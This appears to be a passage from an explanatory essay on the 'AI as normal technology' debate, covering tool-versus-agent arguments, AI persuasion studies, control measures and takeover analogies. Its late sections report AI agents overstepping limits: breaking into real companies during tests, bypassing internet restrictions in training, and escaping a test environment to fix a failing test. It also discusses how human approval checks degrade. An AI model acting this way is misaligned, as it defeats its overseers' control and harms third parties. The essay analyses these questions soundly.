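The persuasion prediction has held up less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against opponents including ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

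The researchers found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts tied with it. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

Strictly speaking, none of this evidence matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing someone's mind about a political issue doesn't require that. The donations come closer, because the donors gave up money, but someone who gives to a children's charity may be glad of it the next day, unlike an engineer who has been talked into handing over a password. Each expert also worked alone and in text, whereas the prediction emphasizes teams with tools. Canvassers are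 presumably less persuasive when nobody can see or hear them.

The study is harder to reconcile with the reason behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected no large gap because they thought people were already close to the limit, but highly skilled and well-paid people were not, at least in text conversations. The tie under speed limits also suggests that people were held back by their slowness, the kind of limitation that Narayanan and Kapoor said rarely matters outside tasks like chess. A closer test would ask people to give up something they had said they wanted to keep and get nothing in return, though it would be hard to run ethically.

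Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in September 2025, before these results. None of the 2026 titles on their list of their most important essays mentions forecasting or persuasion. They have spent the year applying their framework to particular kinds of work and measuring what AI agents can do. A February essay with Justin Curl argues that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. A paper from the same month measures the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably, and in April they introduced a project for testing agents on long, messy tasks.

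In May they asked whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and urged readers in the subtitle not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". The June essay is titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The prediction in "won't" is much easier to prove wrong than an "almost tautological" claim, which makes it more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the view is right.

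### What would prove the view wrong?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI could improve AI, and that the improved AI could then make further improvements faster. Alexander thinks this loop will begin within two to ten years and make most arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. This is his main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and he was surprised to find so little about it in their essay. They gave their usual answer, that the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

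In the body of the guide, they say that their thesis holds even if AI improves itself. In a footnote, they are more cautious, acknowledging that "our whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. The two passages are compatible, since someone can expect a view to survive an event and still be less sure of it afterwards. But a tautology can't become more likely to be wrong, so the footnote shows that the thesis they care about is the stronger one.

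A second condition comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor published with three of the *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed within the next decade. In that case, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful.

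That is a real test, but it comes late. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the statement's first draft, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. All five expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both sides therefore expect ordinary offices in 2027, so seeing them won't show which side is right.

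The five shared an expectation that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. Telling the Future notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, though that isn't the same as doing science without people. If the expectation proves wrong, it would count equally against both camps.

The two sides differ most about what happens afterwards. When they signed, the three signatories from *AI 2027* put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least fifty years. They also think making language models bigger in a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace.

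The statement also expresses more concern about danger than the word "normal" suggests. All five say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. The inventors of the phrase "normal technology" give little support here to anyone who quotes it as a reason not to worry.

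### Phishing filters, spies and an asteroid

Alexander's other objections concern safety, and both sides argue by analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. Filters, secure browsers and user training protect people from it much better than restrictions on writing emails do. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against AI misuse work similarly.

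The AI Futures Project replies with the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have good computer security, but they still worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is their version of alignment. Alexander concludes that it would be better not to have an adversary as capable as the Mossad.

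Each comparison suits the kind of AI that the person making it expects. The phishing example assumes an opponent that ordinary defences can handle, and the Mossad example assumes one that they can't. Alexander accepts that controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and rarely acted on its own. Neither analogy shows which kind of AI is coming.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast both with nuclear war, where more observation won't remove the uncertainty.

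Alexander answers that in early 2020 many people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because it hadn't happened yet. He acknowledges that he could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. He argues only that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

The asteroid analogy suits Alexander quite well. Nobody ignored the asteroid while its chance of impact was 2%, and astronomers kept measuring until they knew whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar for AI, since reducing uncertainty is one of their main policy goals. They disagree with Alexander about what to do before the measurements are in, and the analogy is less helpful there because an asteroid due in 2032 gives everyone several years' notice.

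### Is "normal" the wrong word?

Some readers have found the title a misnomer. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. Few people would call such a world normal. They defend the word by saying that the Industrial Revolution was normal in their sense, since people and institutions adapted to it over generations. But nearly every technology has been normal in that sense, so calling AI normal means only that it won't be an exception.

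Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, Watters (2026) asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, about AI that doesn't work as advertised, and their essay on normal technology. She doesn't think AI has started to work as advertised, and suspects that people have grown used to the false claims. She also rejects predictions of doom, which she says exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond.

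Watters's main objection is that people who call AI normal are telling a story of progress, in which technology moves in one direction and everyone has to go along with it. She takes this argument from the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how companies and military interests shaped factory automation in America after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers present themselves as neutral servants of progress, which protects them from political scrutiny. Watters says the industry always tells us we have no choice, whether it promises doom or abundance, and she argues that we do have one.

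She admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with her that people have a choice. They explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they say their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction" because people's decisions could still lead to very different futures.

But they mean a choice about how to use AI, while she means a choice about whether to use it. The guide says they definitely agree with AI's boosters that AI "is not going away", and the joint statement calls its spread through the economy generally good. The difference matters to a teacher deciding whether to allow chatbots in class. The history of calculators, electricity and printing can show how people adapted to technologies they kept, but not that they have to keep AI.

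## Do these comparisons assume that AI will stay a tool?

The inventions that skeptics compare with AI, such as calculators and printing presses, do nothing until somebody uses them. People who fear losing control of AI worry that it would act without waiting to be used, so they object that comparing it to a printing press assumes an answer to the question in dispute. This objection applies the presupposition test, which the chimpanzee analogy failed. The calculator analogy may fail it too, if it appeals mainly to people who already expect AI to do as it is told.

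In 2012 it was a skeptic who made this complaint, about the people predicting disaster.

### Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, an organisation built around Yudkowsky's ideas about the danger of AI, and decided not to recommend it to donors. One of his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was that the institute took for granted that a very advanced AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as an example of software that works as a tool instead. It plans routes far better than he can, scoring them on things like distance and traffic and showing him the best one. He can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick him.

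He put the difference between a tool and an agent almost as a piece of code:

- A tool calculates which action, *A*, would maximise some parameter, *P*, given a set of data, *D*. Then it shows the user *A*, with its likely effects and the alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out *A*.

Google Maps is a tool that displays the quickest route, while a self-driving car with the same route planner would drive it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software either worked like a tool or could easily be made to, so a tool "ought to be our default picture" of a machine more capable than people. He added, without much confidence, that intelligence itself seemed to involve listing and scoring options before acting on any of them, so programmers could leave out the last step.

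Google Maps illustrates very well what he meant by a tool, but it is evidence about future AI only if programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, a condition he stated himself.

Ajeya Cotra objects to that condition. In the interview with Rob Wiblin in which she brought up the chimpanzee, she said the real difference was that nobody makes today's AI systems by working out what they should look like and writing the code. Google's engineers wrote the parts of Google Maps that score routes and draw the map, so they can check that the program contains no other part that does something else. A language model gets its steps from training, which adjusts its numbers until its outputs score well, and researchers can so far trace only some of what the model does.

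Her point doesn't show that trained systems are agents. A network trained to spot tumours in scans takes no more action than an X-ray machine does. But people can read Google Maps' program to find out whether it is a tool, whereas with a trained system they have to judge from its behaviour.

A tool can also mislead people when it shows its answer to a question harder than finding a route. A driver can see whether the road is blocked, but someone who asks for the best economic policy gets a summary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern repeats Stuart Armstrong's worry that the summary may leave out a drawback people would care about, or describe the plan as attractively as possible.

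Karnofsky later gave up much of his argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he had guessed AI experts had good reasons for being unworried, probably including the difference between tools and agents. After getting to know the experts, he decided that no established field had really studied the question. His longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds two technical reasons. One is that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards, might make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. The other is that modern neural networks make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, which he had expected to be possible. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

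Another piece of his evidence was that he never saw AI researchers use his argument. That seems weaker, since a good argument can go unused for years.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, answered Karnofsky in 2016 with a different objection. Gwern argues that even if people can build excellent tools, they won't leave them as tools, for two reasons.

The economic reason is that a person who checks everything is slow. If human decisions account for half the time a firm takes to make a trade, even infinitely fast software can at most double its trading speed. The same kind of limit kept the hospital waiting eight years for its diagnostic system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to slow change, while Gwern expects firms to remove the bottleneck when it is a person. Both can be right, because a hospital needs a regulator's approval before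 it drops the doctor's signature, while a trading firm may not need anyone's approval to stop having people check its trades.

Chess went through the whole process in about a decade. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players were no longer grandmasters, and they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

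Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, run an experiment or ask for another example will learn more than one that learns only from the data it is given. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show whether the agent would be better by enough to matter.

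Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google constantly tests changes on its users to get them to use the app more, and the app's directions alter the traffic that it then measures. Gwern suggests that Google Maps, taken as a whole, may be a "secret agent". This is clever but stretches the word "agent" a long way. By that standard, a newspaper that changes its front page in response to sales would also be an agent, and perhaps it is one if we include the staff. The example does show that nobody can tell whether software is a tool or an agent without knowing what people have connected it to.

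*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credits Karnofsky with half-foreseeing the generative AI boom, since ChatGPT in its first months did little except answer questions. But it judges that Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate, because people were trying to turn such systems into agents as fast as they could. Three years later that judgement looks better, as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research their agents do.

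Gwern's argument about intelligence has held up less well. Today's models got much of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed collection of text, which is much closer to what Karnofsky had in mind than to a program exploring the world. But a good enough predictor can easily be made to act. Developers write a short program that gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use. The model predicts the next command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts again. This replaces Karnofsky's "show the user *A*" with "carry out *A*" without changing the model itself.

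### Which of the comparisons need the premise?

Altman's calculator comparison doesn't depend on AI staying a tool. A student can hand homework to an agent as easily as to a tool, and the teacher has the same problem. Willison's advice to give a system the text to work on, instead of relying on its memory, also applies to agents. The panel presenter who said generative AI was "just a tool" does assume that it will stay one, and the calculator comparison was the only argument Rodriguez Louro reports. The comparison can't support that assumption, because facts about calculators don't show whether a different machine will choose its own actions.

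Whether the electricity comparison assumes that AI will stay a tool depends on what someone concludes from it. Ng's slogan is about how many industries AI will transform, and agents could transform them as thoroughly as tools could. The forty years that factories took to reorganise are also a fair guide to the obstacles that agents will meet. A firm that adopts an agent probably has more to reorganise than one that adopts a tool, since it must decide what the agent may do without asking. The comparison does assume that AI will stay a tool when someone expects slow adoption to keep AI itself in check. Adoption measures people's decisions to use AI, and an agent that went beyond what its owner allowed could harm a firm that had never adopted it.

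Cowen's argument depends on AI staying a tool, but he never states or defends that premise. The printing press did its damage through what people chose to print, and the wars it fed ended when people stopped fighting them. His advice to take the plunge carries over if AI's harms will also come from human choices that people can later change. Because he recommends radical agnosticism about AI, he can't consistently rule out one of the main possibilities, that it won't stay a tool.

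Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues, who also compare AI with print, argue that AI will stay a tool because making a summary of people's writing bigger won't give it goals. This may be true, but people are also worried about the goals that developers give models. Developers have already turned models into agents by giving them goals and the means to act.

The parrot comparison comes closest to arguing that AI is a tool, because it is a claim about what a language model is. If the model has no intentions, it has no goals of its own. But Margaret Mitchell has said that the phrase "stochastic parrot" doesn't apply to the larger systems that companies build around models, and those are the systems that act. Models are also trained on text full of people pursuing goals, and a good imitation of such a person will include the steps they take. Gwern thought this worry was mostly theoretical until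 GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of an agent. Unlike a parrot repeating a burglar's plan, a program that repeats the plan as a series of commands carries out the burglary if another program runs them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a tool

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". By "tool" they mean something that people keep control of, whereas Karnofsky meant something that doesn't act. They add in a footnote that it is a separate question whether a user does better to think of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern, a co-worker or a tutor. An intern chooses many of her own steps, and an AI system could do the same and still be a tool in their sense, as long as people kept control of it.

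Often only one of the two meanings applies. An employee may decide how to do every part of a job and still be under the control of an employer who sets the budget, sees the accounts and can end the contract. The normal-technology view therefore still holds for AI agents, as long as people can control them. Unlike the panel presenter, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think people can.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's power comes mostly from how people deploy it, and that many of the limits on that power lie outside the system. A model with a good plan for moving money still can't move any from an account it can't access. But a capable enough system might get access by finding a flaw in the bank's software or persuading a clerk to help. The outside limits are only as strong as the people and programs that enforce them, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people are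 easier to persuade than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

They also think control needn't depend on the system's aims. Suppose a bank lets an agent prepare payments, requires a person to approve any above £1,000, keeps a log that the agent can't edit, and gives it no passwords for anything else. These precautions work the same way whether the agent is trying to help the bank or rob it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this sort of control needs no scientific breakthrough, and they expect it to make up more and more of people's work.

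Gwern's example of a trading firm illustrates the difficulty of having a person approve every payment. If the agent sends its supervisor 500 payments in an eight-hour day, the supervisor has less than a minute for each, and after a few months without a bad one will probably stop reading them. Most of the students with rigged calculators noticed nothing wrong, even though they had no quota. A bank can instead check a random sample of payments carefully. This is a sensible fix for honest errors, but it gives less protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once.

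Finally, they say that people can choose to keep AI a tool, and they expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because it would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. This part of their view doesn't assume that AI will stay under control, because it is a recommendation that people keep it there. It might still be bad advice if too few people would follow it. Karnofsky faced the same objection in 2012, when people told him that somebody would build an agent to get ahead of everyone else. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, and that the right response was security measures to stop them. That is reasonable, but it implies that keeping AI a tool would take a good deal of effort.

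### Agents outside their brief in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

There were other cases that summer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions, and the company stopped the run. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal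 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped plans to release a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

People who think AI is becoming an agent had been collecting smaller examples for some time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It argues that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. On this view, an AI that can plan its way around the limits set for it is no longer just a tool.

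A skeptic can describe all of these events without crediting the software with anything like a mind. Companies built programs to break into computers and ran them in test environments that turned out to have gaps. Training had rewarded high scores, so the programs produced commands that tend to lead to high scores. On this view, "the agents wanted to get in" is shorthand for a pattern in the output. Software has done enormous damage before without wanting to. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a faulty program.

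Whether or not the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted anything, they differed from Knight Capital's program. That program repeated a single error very fast, while the agents took steps that nobody had specified, against a target that nobody had given them. Here "agent" just means something that chooses its own steps towards a goal, so someone can accept that they were agents and still insist that they are only software.

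The two descriptions lead to different expectations. If the trouble came from the test environments, repairing them should end it, but if it comes from what training produces, agents will keep finding the gaps that people leave. OpenAI had more trouble in September, after the July attack, which fits the second description slightly better. But the September trouble happened in a training run, which repairs to the hacking tests may not have covered.

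The way these incidents ended partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people were able to stop the agents, pause training and shelve a product. But they acted late. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it finished and four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Isolation is an outside limit meant to work whatever a system's aims are, and it didn't hold. Two of the leading AI companies failed at this kind of control several times in one summer, so it seems harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025, though the failures don't prove that it is impossible, or even that it would be hard for a more careful company.

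### Twenty-four technologies

Someone who trusts the historical comparisons may say that all this is detail, and that people have always kept control of their inventions. The record can be turned into a number. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, with printing, steam and electricity along the way. None has escaped control, in the sense of acting by itself against the wishes of everyone who tried to stop it. Laplace's rule, which gave about 1% for a hundred harmless inventions, gives this for the next one on the list:

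(0 + 1) / (24 + 2) = 1/26 ≈ 4%

The rule treats past cases like draws from a bag that holds an unknown share of bad outcomes, and it begins by treating every possible share as equally likely. That is harmless when there are plenty of draws, but it matters a great deal when there are few. Someone who is worried about agents will say that a steam engine was never going to escape, and that only technologies that choose their own actions should count. If there are no past cases of those, the rule gives:

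(0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 50%

The rule gives 50% for any question on which it has no data, including whether the next such technology will end all disease, so this result isn't evidence of danger.

The narrower class may not be empty, either, because the list includes the domestication of animals. A horse chooses its own steps and sometimes throws its rider, and feral pigs do a lot of damage, but no kind of livestock has taken over from its farmers. Counting domestication as one case in which people kept control lowers the estimate to a third. That case is rather favorable to people, though, since they worry that AI will out-plan them, and no pig could out-plan a farmer. Anyone who prefers Scott Alexander's shaky list of a dozen species that each lost out to a more intelligent one can get a very different answer from the same rule.

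| Past cases | Number | Bad outcomes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Technologies that choose their own actions, counting animals | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Technologies that choose their own actions, without animals | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | 12 | 12 | 93% |

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Each side has a favourite set of past cases, but those cases are more like one another than AI is like any of them.

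The best defence of the 4% is that history is the proper place to start. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as a "historically grounded default" for judging claims that AI is exceptional. This puts the burden of proof on whoever makes such a claim, which is usually right, because people often say that the latest invention is unlike anything before it. It is hard to find a better default for how offices and hospitals will take up AI, because all 24 technologies had to overcome similar obstacles.

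The default is much weaker on the question of control, because almost nothing on the list had the feature that causes the worry. An insurer can learn a lot about burst pipes from the records of 24 houses without fireplaces, but nothing about chimney fires. A default should also change when the facts change. Treating AI as a tool, as Karnofsky did, was a fair default in 2012, when practically every program worked that way, and he revised it when he learned more about how developers were building AI.

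Someone who isn't sure which class AI belongs to can combine them. Suppose they think it 80% likely that AI will be like the 24 technologies for purposes of control, and 20% likely that it will be something new, about which they know nothing:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%

Three quarters of that total comes from the 20%. Adding more inventions that stayed under control to the list would hardly change it, but knowing more about whether AI agents can be controlled would change it a lot. The numbers are invented, but any others that leave a real chance of something new would give a similar result. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about their own view, writing that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

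### Aliens, viruses and companies

People who warn of disaster also compare AI to things their audience has already made up its mind about. Aliens arrive with aims they formed elsewhere and the means to cross space. Anyone who compares AI to a superior alien species, as Stuart Russell did, therefore assumes that AI is an agent, has aims foreign to ours and is stronger than we are. By late 2026 the assumption about agency needs little defence, since companies sell agents and have had to disclose what some of them did.

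The other two assumptions still need their own arguments, because an AI's aims, unlike an alien's, are shaped by data and training that developers choose.

Being an agent doesn't by itself make a system like the ones in the warnings. In Norbert Wiener's example, the sorcerer's apprentice, a broom keeps fetching water long after it should stop. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked whether anyone really doubted that a robot run by a model like ChatGPT, told to fill a cauldron, would fill it and stop. Models already interpret most requests with ordinary common sense, which is some evidence that they won't fail the way the broom did. It is less reassuring about an agent that understands a request and does something else.

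Other doom analogies assume less about agency. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is released. A virus wants nothing, so the comparison leaves open whether AI is an agent, but it assumes that AI can spread by itself and that people can't recall it. Geoffrey Hinton's comparison with nuclear war assumes neither. It describes only how a takeover would end, so someone who thinks a takeover is impossible can agree with it.

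Cotra's comparison of AI to companies suits the question better than her chimpanzee or Karnofsky's map. Companies are made of people, she said, but they often end up pursuing something that isn't an average of what those people want. A company chooses its own steps, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It isn't an alien either, because people create it, laws limit it and courts can close it down. Skeptics can point to how well these controls usually work, and worriers can point to the companies that hid what they knew about tobacco or asbestos for decades. The comparison fails on the point that matters most for control, because a company can act only through its people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.
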